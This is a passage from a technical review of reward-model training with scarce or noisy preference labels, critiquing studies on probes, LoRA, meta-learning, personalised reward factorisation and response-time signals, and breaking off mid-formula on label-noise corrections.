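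Pan writes that DoRA clearly beat full fine-tuning on reasoning but gives no figures. Pan also leaves separate tests of each technique to later work. The results show that partial tuning works in small models, but with training sets of 42,000 to 182,000 comparisons, they don't show that it reduces the number of labels needed.

A LoRA's rank may matter less than its other settings. In *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025), where language models predict people's answers to questions, neither higher ranks nor full fine-tuning reliably beat rank 8. That task resembles preference prediction, but the models were not reward models.

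### Learning rate, passes and early stopping

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and the number of epochs is the number of passes over the data. Published settings mostly come from large datasets and can give very poor results on a small one.

| Study | What it trained | Learning rate | Comparisons per update | Passes | Updates if the set had 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
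| Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward* | A 7-billion-parameter reward model | 0.000001 | 64 | 1 | 8 |
| Pan | 400-million-parameter reward models | 0.00002 to 0.00008 | 256 | 1 | 2 |
| Galatolo and Beloucif | Policies, with LoRA | 0.0001 | 64 | 1 | 8 |

With Adam, the usual training algorithm, one update moves each weight by about the learning rate. Eight updates at a learning rate of 0.000001 would leave a new score layer close to its random starting weights, so the model would underfit. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more passes fix this, but they also make the model fit the labels more closely, including the wrong ones.

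A probe avoids most of this tuning. With a penalty on the squared weights, training has a single best solution, which standard software finds in seconds or minutes. The only choices left are the layer and the strength of the penalty.

For LoRA and full fine-tuning, the usual safeguard is early stopping, in which the developer sets some comparisons aside and stops training when results on them stop improving. If 100 of the 500 labels go into this validation set, measured accuracy has a margin of about 9 points either way, so the stopping point that looks best depends partly on chance. The loss on those comparisons is often a better guide, because it rises when the model becomes overconfident even if its accuracy stays the same. The developer can also use cross-validation to choose the number of passes, then train on all 500 labels for that many passes. The studies in the table all trained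 for one pass, so they don't show how well early stopping works on small sets.

### A probe and LoRA with the same 500 labels

Galatolo and Beloucif, of Uppsala University, compared a probe directly with a LoRA classifier. The probe estimates the probability *f*(*h*) that a response with activations *h* is a preferred one. For each comparison, its loss is

$$L=-\log f(h_{\text{chosen}})-\log\big(1-f(h_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad f(h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

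This has the form of Askell and colleagues' GOOD/BAD loss rather than the Bradley-Terry loss. It uses one threshold, *b*, to separate good responses from bad ones across all prompts. The probe did this poorly and was 5 to 15 points less accurate on single responses than on pairs. A probe trained on differences between the two responses in each pair wouldn't need a common threshold and might do better.

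The direct comparison used Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion parameters and 500 labels from each dataset. Nectar was built to train the chatbot Starling-7B on AI feedback.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Probe accuracy | LoRA classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | People | 57.7% ± 1.6 | 56.5% |
| Nectar | AI | 75.3% ± 4.0 | 85.5% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 62.1% ± 3.1 | 57.2% |

The comparison between the probe and LoRA is best read as a draw, and it covers only one small model. Galatolo and Beloucif stress that the probe won on two datasets out of three, but LoRA's lead on Nectar is larger than the probe's two leads combined, so LoRA's average is slightly higher. On the only dataset with human labels, the difference is 1.2 points, which is within the probe's margin of error. The paper also omits the LoRA classifier's training settings, which could easily move its accuracy by several points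 when there are only 500 labels. A probe takes under a minute to train, so a developer can try both methods and compare them by cross-validation.

On larger models, probes reached up to 61.5% on HH-RLHF before alignment training. A probe can score higher than the rate at which people agree on such comparisons, which is about 63%, although Galatolo and Beloucif treat that rate as the ceiling and describe 61.5% as close to it. If labelling errors are equal and independent, as assumed earlier, probes that score 57.7% and 61.5% would actually be right about 65% and 73% of the time.

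The researchers also asked each model directly which response was better, without using any labels. Gemma 3 4B reached 85.0% accuracy on Nectar this way, compared with 77.7% for the same model's probe. On HH-RLHF, no model they asked did better than about 51%. Asking a model seems to work when another AI made the labels, which is when a developer least needs human labels.

### Using the probe to label 50,000 pairs

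The probe's main purpose is to create training data for a policy. Galatolo and Beloucif fitted it to 500 labelled comparisons, used it to pick the better response in up to 50,000 unlabelled pairs, and trained policies on those choices. They trained with DPO and three variants, including IPO, whose loss is meant to reduce overfitting. An AI judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, then compared the policies' answers on 500 prompts.

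The table gives the results for HH-RLHF. Each cell shows two win rates as percentages of prompts, first for the policy trained on probe labels, then for the policy trained on the original human labels. The remaining prompts were ties.

| Model | DPO, against 500 human labels | DPO, against 50,000 human labels | IPO, against 50,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 47.0 / 28.6 | 31.6 / 65.6 | 84.6 / 14.0 |
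| Gemma 3 4B | 38.0 / 37.6 | 24.0 / 67.0 | 21.0 / 6.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.2 / 30.2 | 33.6 / 60.6 | 34.4 / 44.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.8 / 30.4 | 25.9 / 62.7 | 60.8 / 7.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 27.6 / 30.4 | 17.0 / 63.0 | 22.8 / 36.2 |

When each method had 500 human labels, the probe method beat the baseline on four of the five models, but only its leads on Qwen 3 14B and Llama 3.2 3B are clearly larger than chance would produce on 500 prompts. The baseline may also have been undertrained. The listed settings include a warm-up that raises the learning rate to its full value over the first 100 updates. If these settings applied to the baseline, one pass through 500 comparisons would have ended after eight updates, with the learning rate still below a tenth of its full value.

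The probe method clearly lost to 50,000 human labels with DPO on every model. The abstract calls it competitive in most settings with baselines trained on 50 to 100 times more labels, but the tables behind that claim count ties as successes. Counting only wins and losses on HH-RLHF, it beat the human labels in 3 of 20 tests, all with IPO.

The IPO results are hard to trust. Across the three datasets, policies trained with IPO on random labels beat those trained on probe labels in 12 of 15 tests. Random labels contain no information about preferences, so IPO was probably making the models worse, and good labels may have made them worse faster. Galatolo and Beloucif report garbled outputs in the IPO tests of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 0.6B.

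The DPO baseline needed between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels to match the probe with 500. With 1,000 labels, the baseline still lost on four of the five models, and with 2,500 it won on all five. The probe therefore reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, not the factor of one hundred given in the paper's conclusion. The reduction might be even smaller against a better-trained baseline.

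The formula for random flips gives a similar answer. If the probe's labels match the human ones 57.7% to 61.5% of the time and the mismatches are random, 50,000 probe labels hold at most as much information as about 1,200 to 2,600 human labels. The two answers may be close partly by luck, since a probe repeats the same kinds of mistake and its errors aren't really random.

Four people recruited on campus also compared answers from three of the trained policies. The text gives 250 comparisons in total, but the table's caption gives 250 for each of the six results. The percentages fit only a total of 250, or about 40 comparisons per result.

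In Galatolo and Beloucif's tables, people and the AI judge sometimes disagreed on the direction of a result, although the paper concludes that they agreed on all six. For Llama 3.2 3B with IPO, people preferred the probe-trained policy to the one trained on human labels by 76.2% to 19.0%, while the AI judge preferred the one trained on human labels by 44.8% to 34.4%. They also disagreed about the same policy's results against random labels. Nearly all the evidence comes from the AI judge, so even the saving of two to five times needs confirmation from human readers.

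### Preferences that alignment training may hide

The case for a probe is stronger if alignment training has made a model worse at recognising what a particular group likes. Galatolo and Beloucif looked for this in PRISM, a dataset of human preferences that records each person's background. They plotted the activations of chosen and rejected responses, grouped by the users' location and age. In the base version of Llama 3.2 1B, the centres of the chosen and rejected clusters were visibly apart. In the version with instruction and preference training, they were much closer or no longer distinct. On the standard datasets, the same kind of training usually moved the centres further apart.

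The researchers say that alignment erases this structure, but a plot cannot establish that. A plot compresses thousands of dimensions into two, so a preference can disappear from it while a probe can still detect it in the full activations. Comparing probe accuracy on PRISM before and after alignment would test the claim, but the researchers do not report this comparison. On the other three datasets, alignment changed probe accuracy by less than 3 points. Anyone adapting a reward model to an unusual group has good reason to try the base model as well as the aligned one.

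In a follow-up test, the researchers fitted a probe to 500 labels from African users aged 18 to 24 and used it to label all of the roughly 27,000 PRISM comparisons. They then measured how closely the trained policies' answers resembled responses from that group's data. The policy trained on the probe's labels scored higher than one trained on all the group's own labels in six of eight tests, although the researchers report seven in the text. This resemblance is a weak measure of whether those users would like the answers.

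### Forgetting general preferences

Training on a narrow target set can also make a reward model worse at judging everything else. Cheng and colleagues studied this in 2023 by training Meta's first LLaMA model on general preferences and then on customised ones. For the customised set, ChatGPT answered 13,000 questions in the style of a researcher, a business manager, a poet and a talk-show host, and the reward model for each style was trained to prefer that style's answers. The labels therefore came from the instructions to ChatGPT, not from anyone's choices. The set also had 52,000 comparisons, far more than a small target set would have.

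General training raised average accuracy on the customised comparisons from 77.9% to 83.1%. During customised training, however, accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons fell. Two measures slowed the fall at little cost:

- Using more varied data in the general stage preserved more of the general accuracy. It lowered customised accuracy by 0.9 points.
- Adding a language-modelling loss in the customised stage also helped. As in Askell and colleagues' pre-training, the model had to predict the preferred text as well as score it. With a weight of 0.1, this loss lowered customised accuracy by only 0.2 points, but with a weight of 1 the cost was substantial.

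The starting model also mattered. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on instructions and answers, lost general accuracy faster than LLaMA did.

Forgetting can do harm even if the developer only cares about the target preferences. A policy trained to be witty still has to give correct answers, and a reward model that no longer favors correct answers will reward witty ones that are wrong. Developers can easily use public comparisons to measure the reward model's general accuracy before and after adaptation, without using any of the scarce labels.

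*FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) started with reward models for robot tasks such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. It adapted them to a new style, such as closing the drawer from the right, using 20 to 400 comparisons with synthetic labels, about 10% of which were wrong. Full fine-tuning often made the reward model overfit to the new style, so that robots trained on it could no longer do the original task. The paper calls this catastrophic reward forgetting.

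In six simulated tasks, each with two sizes of dataset, LoRA of rank 16 preserved more of the original performance than full fine-tuning in all 12 tests. With 200 comparisons on pressing a button, for example, the robot's average score on the original task was 1,044 with LoRA and 210 with full fine-tuning. LoRA also learned the new style better in eight of the tests, but adapted less in the other four. The reward models' layers are only 256 units wide, so rank 16 trains an eighth as many parameters as full fine-tuning. In a language model, the fraction would be far smaller.

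Another option is to mix the original comparisons with the new ones. When Marta and colleagues did this, in 11 of the 12 tests the model performed better on the original task than it did after full fine-tuning on the new comparisons alone. This requires the original data, which someone adapting a published reward model may not have.

LoRA doesn't always protect a language model. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained 8-billion-parameter reward models with rank-16 LoRA on labels from a smaller model. Many did well on held-out comparisons from the same dataset but poorly on other datasets about the same quality, such as helpfulness. The researchers suspected that training had pulled the network's features towards quirks of one dataset. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero, does nothing specific to prevent this when it acts on the original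 weights. They instead added a penalty for moving away from the original network's activations:

$$L = L_{\text{preference}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{dT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|h_t-h_t^{\text{original}}\right\|^2$$

Here *h*<sub>t</sub> is the final layer's hidden state at token *t* of a response, *T* is the number of tokens in the response, and *d* is the number of features. The full loss adds this penalty for both responses. A small λ lets training change the network freely, while a very large λ makes the method close to training a new score layer on a frozen network.

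The penalty gave the best or joint best result in 41 of 60 comparisons with other training methods, but it didn't remove the problem. A Qwen model trained with the penalty on HelpSteer3 was still 2.6 points less accurate on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons than the smaller model that had labelled its training data.

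## Can a reward model learn a new person's or task's preferences from a few dozen examples?

Most people will never supply anywhere near 500 comparisons. Participants in the PRISM dataset had only 5.7 conversations each on average (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*). With 20 comparisons, a linear probe on 4,096 features has about 200 weights per comparison. That is too few comparisons to determine the weights on their own, so researchers usually also use other people or tasks for which they have more data. Training on many tasks so that a few examples are enough to learn the next one is called meta-learning.

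### Robots that had already practised ten tasks

In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) applied meta-learning to simulated robots. A person watches two short clips of a robot and picks the better one. The reward model scores each moment of each clip, and the Bradley-Terry formula compares the clips' total scores.

The training method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), repeats three steps:

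1. For each practice task, make a trial update to the current starting weights ψ, using that task's comparisons *D*<sub>i</sub>.
2. Measure the loss on the task after the trial update.
3. Adjust ψ to lower these losses, and discard the trial updates.

As a formula, with step sizes α for the trial update and β for the adjustment, this is

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi-\beta\,\nabla_\psi\sum_i L\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla_\psi L(\psi,D_i),\,D_i\big)$$

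Unlike ordinary pre-training, which optimizes weights to do well on the practice tasks without further training, MAML optimizes them to do well after a little more training, which is what a developer with few labels needs.

The practice tasks came from Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as pushing a block. Hejna and Sadigh used ten of these tasks in 25 variations each, with 6,000 comparisons per variation. A program labelled all 1.5 million comparisons using the simulator's true reward.

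On a new task, the system collects labels in batches while the robot practises. After each batch, the reward model returns to its meta-learned weights and adapts again to all the labels so far. The researchers compared this with a version that started from the same meta-learned weights but continued training after each batch without resetting, and with PEBBLE, an earlier method that used no practice tasks. They also trained a policy directly on the true reward to see how well the robot could do.

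When a program labeled the comparisons, the method used 200 to 2,500 of them on each of six new tasks, a twentieth as many as PEBBLE originally used. Its policies did as well as those trained on the true reward on every task except pressing a button. PEBBLE couldn't learn a useful policy with that few comparisons, and skipping the resets gave results in between.

In the main tests with human labels, one expert familiar with the field and the simulators answered 36 to 100 questions per task. *Sample-Efficient Training for Robots*, a news summary of the work, gives success rates for two of the tasks. With 64 comparisons on closing a window, the new method succeeded 100% of the time and PEBBLE 10%. With 100 comparisons on closing a door, the new method succeeded 95% of the time and PEBBLE 75%. Each figure comes from only two training runs. PEBBLE may have done better on the door than on the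 window because a robot can shut a door by slamming its arm into it, without learning to use the handle.

The algorithm that chose the questions tended to pick pairs of clips on which several copies of the reward model disagreed. People found these questions hard to answer because the two clips often looked identical. Hejna and Sadigh let the expert skip such questions, and chose half of the questions about windows and doors at random.

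Four people also trained a simulated arm to reach a target, with 48 comparisons each. The new method beat PEBBLE for all four, but its results began to decline when a person's choices matched the true goal less than 75% of the time. Text labellers may be close to that limit. The earlier estimate for Anthropic's crowdworkers, which assumes they erred as often as the researchers, was 75.5%. The training procedure may contribute to the decline because it continues until the reward model fits 95% of the labels. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the model has to fit most of the wrong ones too.

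These experiments are good evidence that a reward model can learn a new task from a few dozen labels if it has already been trained on similar tasks. They are weaker evidence that it can learn personal taste, because everyone knew the goal and the labels recorded which clip came closer to it. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better when the new task is very unlike the earlier ones.

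### Averaging examples into prototypes

Prototypical networks, a method from image recognition, adapt to new classes without further training. To recognise a new kind of bird from five photographs, the network turns each photograph into a vector and averages the five vectors to get a prototype for that class. It then assigns a new photograph to the class whose prototype is nearest to the photograph's vector.

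The simplest version for preferences has one prototype for chosen responses, *c*<sub>+</sub>, and one for rejected responses, *c*<sub>−</sub>. A response with features *h* scores higher the closer it is to the chosen prototype and the further it is from the rejected one:

$$r(h)=\|h-c_-\|^2-\|h-c_+\|^2=2\,(c_+-c_-)\cdot h+\text{constant}$$

This is a linear reward whose weights are the average chosen response minus the average rejected one. Nothing is fitted, so the method can't memorise 20 labels as a probe can. If a share ε of the labels flips at random, the expected weight vector shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε but keeps its direction, so the expected ranking stays the same. But averages ignore how features vary together. If correct answers also tend to be long, length gets a large weight even when people don't care about it.

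Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied prototypes to reward models for language in *Prototypical Reward Network for Data-Efficient RLHF*. They report that their method, Proto-RM, matched and usually beat conventional reward models with significantly less human feedback.

### A few weights per person

Film recommendation systems face much the same problem as personal reward models. A new customer has rated only a handful of films, but thousands of other customers have rated many, and their tastes tend to vary along a few dimensions. In 2025, two research groups independently applied this idea to reward models. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, give each person *u* the reward

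$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

The φ<sub>k</sub> are base reward functions shared by everyone, and the weights *w*<sub>u,k</sub> are specific to each person *u*. Training on many people's comparisons fits both. For a new person, the base functions stay fixed and only the *K* weights need fitting.

Suppose one base function rewards brevity and another rewards detail. A short answer scores 2.0 on brevity and 0.5 on detail, while a long answer scores 0.5 and 1.5. The short answer therefore leads by 1.5 on brevity and trails by 1.0 on detail. For someone who weights brevity at 0.8 and detail at 0.2, the short answer's overall lead is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 1.0, and the model predicts a 73% chance that they choose it. For someone with the weights reversed, the lead is −0.5 and the chance is 38%.

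Fitting fewer weights can greatly tighten the error bound for linear rewards. With ten comparisons, the bound's factor √(*d*/*n*) is 20 for a probe with 4,096 features and 0.8 for six base functions. The smaller figure assumes that the base functions can express the new person's preferences. If nobody in the training data cared about humour, no mixture of the functions is likely to reward it.

LoRe, Bose and colleagues' method, freezes an existing reward model and learns a linear layer that turns its 4,096 features into the base scores. Each person's weights on these scores are non-negative and add up to 1. Because the weights can't be negative, representing someone who dislikes what one base function rewards requires another function that rewards the opposite.

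LoRe's largest test used simulated people. The PersonalLLM dataset has responses scored by ten reward models, and each simulated person's preferences are a weighted mixture of those scores. With nine comparisons from each new person, LoRe predicted the choices of the most diverse group with 93.3% accuracy. A single Bradley-Terry reward model shared by everyone reached 86.4%. The test favours LoRe because the simulated preferences have exactly the structure it assumes.

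Bose and colleagues also tested LoRe on two sets of human labels. For Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, they split 40 labellers into 20 for training and 20 new ones, who supplied 50 comparisons each. LoRe scored 66.2% on the new labellers and the shared model 60.0%. LoRe's lead fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each training labeller supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100. Its lead was larger on PRISM, where it reached 71.0% and the shared model 61.0% with fewer than four comparisons per new person.

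Ten points is a large gain from four labels. A fixed mixture of linear scores is itself a linear score, so LoRe with the same weights for everyone could do no more than the shared model. Its lead must come from the personal weights or from differences in how the two models were trained.

### A test with 28 volunteers

PReF, the version by Shenfeld and colleagues, allows any real weights but penalizes large ones, and chooses questions to reduce uncertainty about the person's preferences. With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. Using more than six base functions improved results only slightly.

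PReF learns its base functions best when several people have labelled the same pair of responses, which is rare in public datasets. Each PRISM participant had their own conversations, so the researchers used language models to simulate users and label shared pairs. Their PRISM results therefore don't measure human preferences directly.

The one test with real people had 28 volunteers, who each made 30 comparisons. The first 15 were used to fit the volunteer's weights, with base functions learned entirely from simulated users. In the last 15, the volunteer chose between a default answer from GPT-4o and a version personalised with those weights. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

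This is encouraging because the volunteers judged finished answers after only 15 comparisons. But the gain could have come from shared tastes. If nearly all the volunteers liked shorter answers than GPT-4o writes by default, a single set of weights for everyone would have won too. Showing some volunteers answers tuned to another volunteer's weights would show whether the gain came from individual or shared tastes.

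### Adapting without changing any weights

A language model can also adapt to examples in its prompt without further training, which is called in-context learning. For example, a developer can put 20 of a person's comparisons in the prompt and ask the model which of two new responses that person would prefer.

Some reward models are built for this. Group preference optimisation (GPO) trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next preference from the features of earlier ones. Variational preference learning (VPL) compresses a person's comparisons into a vector and feeds the vector to a shared reward model. Shenfeld and colleagues compared VPL with PReF on simulated users:

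| Comparisons from the new user | VPL | PReF |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | 77% |
| 10 | 80% | 83% |
| 20 | 80% | 85% |

The paper's text describes these figures as a measure of how well each method ranks responses, but the table's caption calls them win rates. VPL did as well as PReF with five comparisons but did not improve between ten and twenty. PReF, which fits weights, made better use of the extra data.

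Another approach turns the examples into written instructions. SynthesizeMe has a language model reason about why a person made earlier choices, write a description of that person, and use it to guide later judgements. The person can read and correct this description, unlike a vector of weights. People can also write down their preferences themselves, as PRISM's participants did. Shenfeld and colleagues put these written preferences in the prompt, and an AI judge preferred the resulting answers to unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. PReF reached 76.7% after five comparisons. However, language models playing the users provided both PReF's comparisons and the verdicts, so the written preferences might do better with the people who wrote them.

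*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that works inside the network. It has three steps:

1. Give the model a few examples of correct judgements, such as which of two responses better meets a criterion, and average its internal activations as it produces each verdict.
2. Select the attention heads (groups of attention weights) that are best suited to scoring. A reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the selection.
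3. Apply the averages to those heads when the model judges a new response, and read the score from the probabilities of its possible verdicts.

Like a prototype, an average of this kind can't memorise individual examples, but the selection step can still overfit. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so a search through combinations of them will find some that fit a few dozen labels by chance.

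### What happened when others re-ran these methods

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, tested most of these methods on the two sets of human labels that Bose and colleagues had used. Their own method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), combines MAML with personal weights. Training looks for starting weights *w*<sub>0</sub> from which one small step on a person's comparisons *D*<sub>u</sub> gives good personal weights:

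$$w_u=w_0-\alpha\,\nabla_{w} L(w_0,D_u)$$

MRM has just two base functions. Its training also gives more weight to people whose choices are still hard to predict after adaptation.

The table shows percentage accuracy on people who supplied no training data, averaged over 20 random splits. Each new user supplied about three conversations in PRISM and 50 comparisons for the summaries.

| Method | How it uses the new person's choices | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
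|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Bradley-Terry model | It doesn't | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| LoRe | Fits weights to them | 63.1 | 68.6 |
| MRM | Fits weights from a meta-learned start | 64.9 | 69.0 |
| GPO | Reads them as input | 64.2 | 68.0 |
| VPL | Compresses them into a vector | 64.0 | 67.7 |
| SynthesizeMe, prompt only | Writes a description of the person | 63.4 | 66.3 |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | Writes a description of the person | 64.5 | 68.0 |

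In the PRISM re-run, LoRe did worse than the shared model, which ignores individual differences. Bose and colleagues had reported that LoRe led by ten points with the same number of people and the same kind of split. LoRe scored almost 8 points lower in the re-run than in their test, and the shared model scored 3 points higher. The cause is unclear. In a second re-run, by Lee and colleagues, LoRe again did worse, scoring 88.6% against the shared model's 90.5% on the most diverse group of simulated people from PersonalLLM. They trained all the weights of a much smaller language model, so their test is not an exact repeat.

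Cai and colleagues report a higher score for MRM on PRISM, 65.2%, but that version uses features from a newer reward model than most of its rivals use. The table gives the version with the older features, which beats the shared model by 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on the summaries. The meta-learned starting point seems to matter, since accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, the same as LoRe's, when they removed it and fitted each person's weights independently.

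MRM's small lead may come partly from a better shared model rather than from personalisation. On PRISM, it adapts to each new person with a single Adam update at a learning rate of 0.001, so their weights may hardly differ from everyone else's. The researchers do find that accuracy rises as new people supply more comparisons, so adaptation has some effect. Testing MRM on new people with the starting weights alone would show how much.

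They also found that MRM was only 37.9% accurate for the tenth of new PRISM users it predicted worst. They consider these users hard to learn, and MRM did predict them better than the other methods did. But chance could produce a similar figure. If a model were 65% accurate for every user and each user had ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37%.

Both datasets may be poor tests of personalisation. Stiennon and colleagues told their labellers how to judge summaries, which would tend to reduce personal differences. PRISM's participants were free to disagree, but each made very few choices. In a better dataset, a few hundred people would each label the same hundred or more pairs according to their own taste, with some pairs repeated to distinguish taste from carelessness.

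Lee and colleagues estimate a range of possible preferences for each person to try to account for the shortage of data. Their method, variational reward factorisation, makes an estimate from each comparison, calculates its uncertainty, and gives more weight to the more certain estimates. The range narrows as comparisons accumulate, and the model needs no further training for new people. During training, the method also reduces the influence of uncertain predictions, measuring uncertainty by how much the base functions disagree about a pair, given the person's weights. Predictions for someone known to value brevity and detail equally would therefore count as uncertain, even after a thousand consistent choices. Lee and colleagues report that their method outperformed all the others they tried on both simulated and human data.

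### A proof that in-context adaptation can stay biased

If GPO and VPL gain little from a person's choices, they may have too few examples. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) argue in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a deeper obstacle would remain even with unlimited examples.

Like Zhu and colleagues, they assume Bradley-Terry choices and a reward that is linear in known features, with weights θ. Each comparison has a difference vector *v*, the second response's features minus the first's, and a label *z*, which is +1 if the person chose the second response and −1 otherwise. The model is a transformer with one layer and linear attention, a simplified form that is easier to analyse. After reading *N* comparisons, it predicts the score gap for a new pair with difference vector *v*<sub>new</sub> as

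$$\hat g=\hat\mu^{\top}U\,v_{\text{new}},\qquad \hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} z_j v_j$$

The vector μ̂ is the average chosen response minus the average rejected one, which the simplest prototype method uses as its weights. The matrix *U* comes from training on many other people's preferences and stays fixed for each new person.

Sun and colleagues first prove that training this model is easy. The loss has a single minimum, and as *N* grows the best *U* approaches its ideal value, so bad optimisation can't explain what follows. With unlimited comparisons from a new person, μ̂ settles at

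$$\mu(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\tanh\left(\tfrac12\,v\cdot\theta\right)v\right]$$

The model estimates the person's weights by multiplying this vector by a fixed matrix. The estimate would be right for everybody only if that multiplication undid the tanh, which is nonlinear. Their second theorem states that for some distributions of features and people, the predicted probabilities remain wrong for some people no matter how many comparisons the model reads.

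A case with one feature shows the problem. Let *v* be +1 or −1 equally often, so that μ(θ) is tanh(θ/2). A person with θ = 1 chooses the response with more of the feature 73% of the time, and μ is 0.46, so *U* has to be 2.16 to recover the correct weight. Someone with θ = 4 chooses it 98% of the time, and μ is 0.96. With the same *U*, this person's estimated weight is 2.1 instead of 4, and the predicted probability is 89% instead of 98%. More comparisons would only bring the estimate closer to 2.1.

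### Do the labels lack the information?

Sun and colleagues draw the much broader conclusion that adaptation from binary labels is impossible even for expressive transformers with unlimited data, because a label records only which response won and not by how much. The theorem doesn't support that. In the one-feature case, μ = 0.964 is enough to recover the true weight, since 2 artanh(0.964) = 4. The strength of a preference can be inferred from how often someone makes a choice, though not from a single choice. Someone who picks a response 98% of the time has a stronger preference than someone who picks it 73% of the time.

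The same holds with many features. The vector μ(θ) is the gradient of the function

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[2\log\cosh\left(\tfrac12\,v\cdot\theta\right)\right]$$

Sun and colleagues assume for their first theorem that the difference vectors span the whole feature space. Under this assumption, *F* is strictly convex, so its gradient is different at every point, and two people with different weights always produce different values of μ. Enough binary labels therefore determine the weights completely. LoRe's fitting step amounts to ordinary logistic regression, which recovers them.

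The proof shows only that a fixed linear decoder fails. It places no limit on the nonlinear functions that a deeper transformer can compute. Biased probabilities also don't always lead to the wrong choice. In the one-feature case, the model underestimates the second person's certainty but still picks the response that person is more likely to prefer. If the difference vectors follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, μ(θ) is the covariance matrix times θ, multiplied by a positive number. One fixed matrix can then recover the direction of every person's weights, so the rankings are correct and only the confidence is wrong. For other distributions, the direction can be wrong too.

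### Response times as a second signal

The remedy that Sun and colleagues propose is to record how long each choice takes. People tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when two options are close. Psychologists often describe this with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up at a rate equal to the score gap *g*, with random noise on top, until it reaches an upper or a lower boundary. With suitable units, the average label and the average decision time *t* are

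$$\mathbb{E}[z]=\tanh\left(\tfrac{g}{2}\right),\qquad \mathbb{E}[t]=\frac{1}{2g}\tanh\left(\tfrac{g}{2}\right)$$

Dividing one by the other cancels the tanh:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}=2g$$

For a gap of 1, the average label is 0.46 and the average time is 0.23, so the ratio is 2. For a gap of 4, they are 0.96 and 0.12, so the ratio is 8. The ratio grows linearly with the gap, so a fixed matrix is now enough. Sun and colleagues prove that if the transformer uses these ratios instead of the labels, its error for any new person goes to zero as the data grows.

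However, the cancellation works for averages, so the proof requires many people with identical preferences to answer every comparison. A developer adapting to one individual has only one label and one response time per comparison. Dividing a single label by a single time overstates the gap on average, because an occasional very fast response produces a huge ratio. With text, two long answers also take longer to compare than two short ones, however strong the preference. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably.

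The experiments used simulated people and two models, the one-layer model and GPT-2, a small language model (124 million parameters). The unfamiliar group's weights came from a different distribution than the weights of the people in training.

| Input | People | One-layer model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | Familiar | 93.6% | 92.5% |
| Choices only | Unfamiliar | 78.3% | 69.4% |
| Choices and times | Familiar | 87.8% | 90.5% |
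| Choices and times | Unfamiliar | 89.1% | 87.5% |

Response times raised accuracy on unfamiliar people by 11 and 18 points but lowered it slightly on familiar ones. GPT-2 has many layers and no fixed linear decoder, so the theorem doesn't explain why it did so badly on unfamiliar people when given only their choices. A simpler explanation is that training had biased its predictions toward people like those in its training data.

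The human data came from an experiment in which 42 participants chose between options that each contained two snacks, and would receive one snack at random from the option they chose. Each option had five features, based on the participant's own ratings of the snacks. The researchers set aside a group of participants as the unfamiliar type and trained GPT-2 on the rest. Adding response times raised accuracy on the unfamiliar group from 58.1% to 60.5% with 4 example choices, and from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16.

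This suggests that response times carry useful information about real preferences, at least for snacks. The tables don't include ordinary logistic regression fitted to the same 16 choices, which would have only five weights to learn and wouldn't have the bias the theorem describes. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether response times help because the labels lack information or because the model uses the labels poorly.

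## Which corrections for noisy labels help when the set is small?

Most preference datasets record only which response won, so a developer can't use labellers' response times to tell a slip from a firm choice. A developer can instead change the training loss to allow for wrong labels, look for the labels most likely to be wrong, or ask labellers how much better the winner was. Researchers developed most of these methods on tens of thousands of labels, and some become risky with 500.

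### Two corrections for random flips

The simplest corrections assume that every label has the same known chance ε of being reversed. Let the margin *t* be the labelled winner's score minus the loser's. The Bradley-Terry loss is log(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>). Reversing the label changes it to log(1 + e<sup>t</sup>), which equals log(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>) + *t*.

Label smoothing gives the recorded label a weight of 1 − ε and the opposite label a weight of ε:

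$$L_{\text{smooth}}(t)=(1-\varepsilon)\log(1+e^{-t})+\varepsilon\log(1+e^{t})=\log(1+e^{-t})+\varepsilon t$$

The slope of this loss is ε − σ(−*t*), so the minimum lies at *t* = log((1 − ε)/ε). When ε is 0.2, the minimum is at *t* = 1.39, where the model gives the labelled winner an 80% chance of being preferred. Above that value the loss rises, so training pulls overconfident scores back.

The unbiased correction has a different aim. Averaged over random flips, the loss on the noisy labels should equal the ordinary loss on the clean ones. The function that achieves this is

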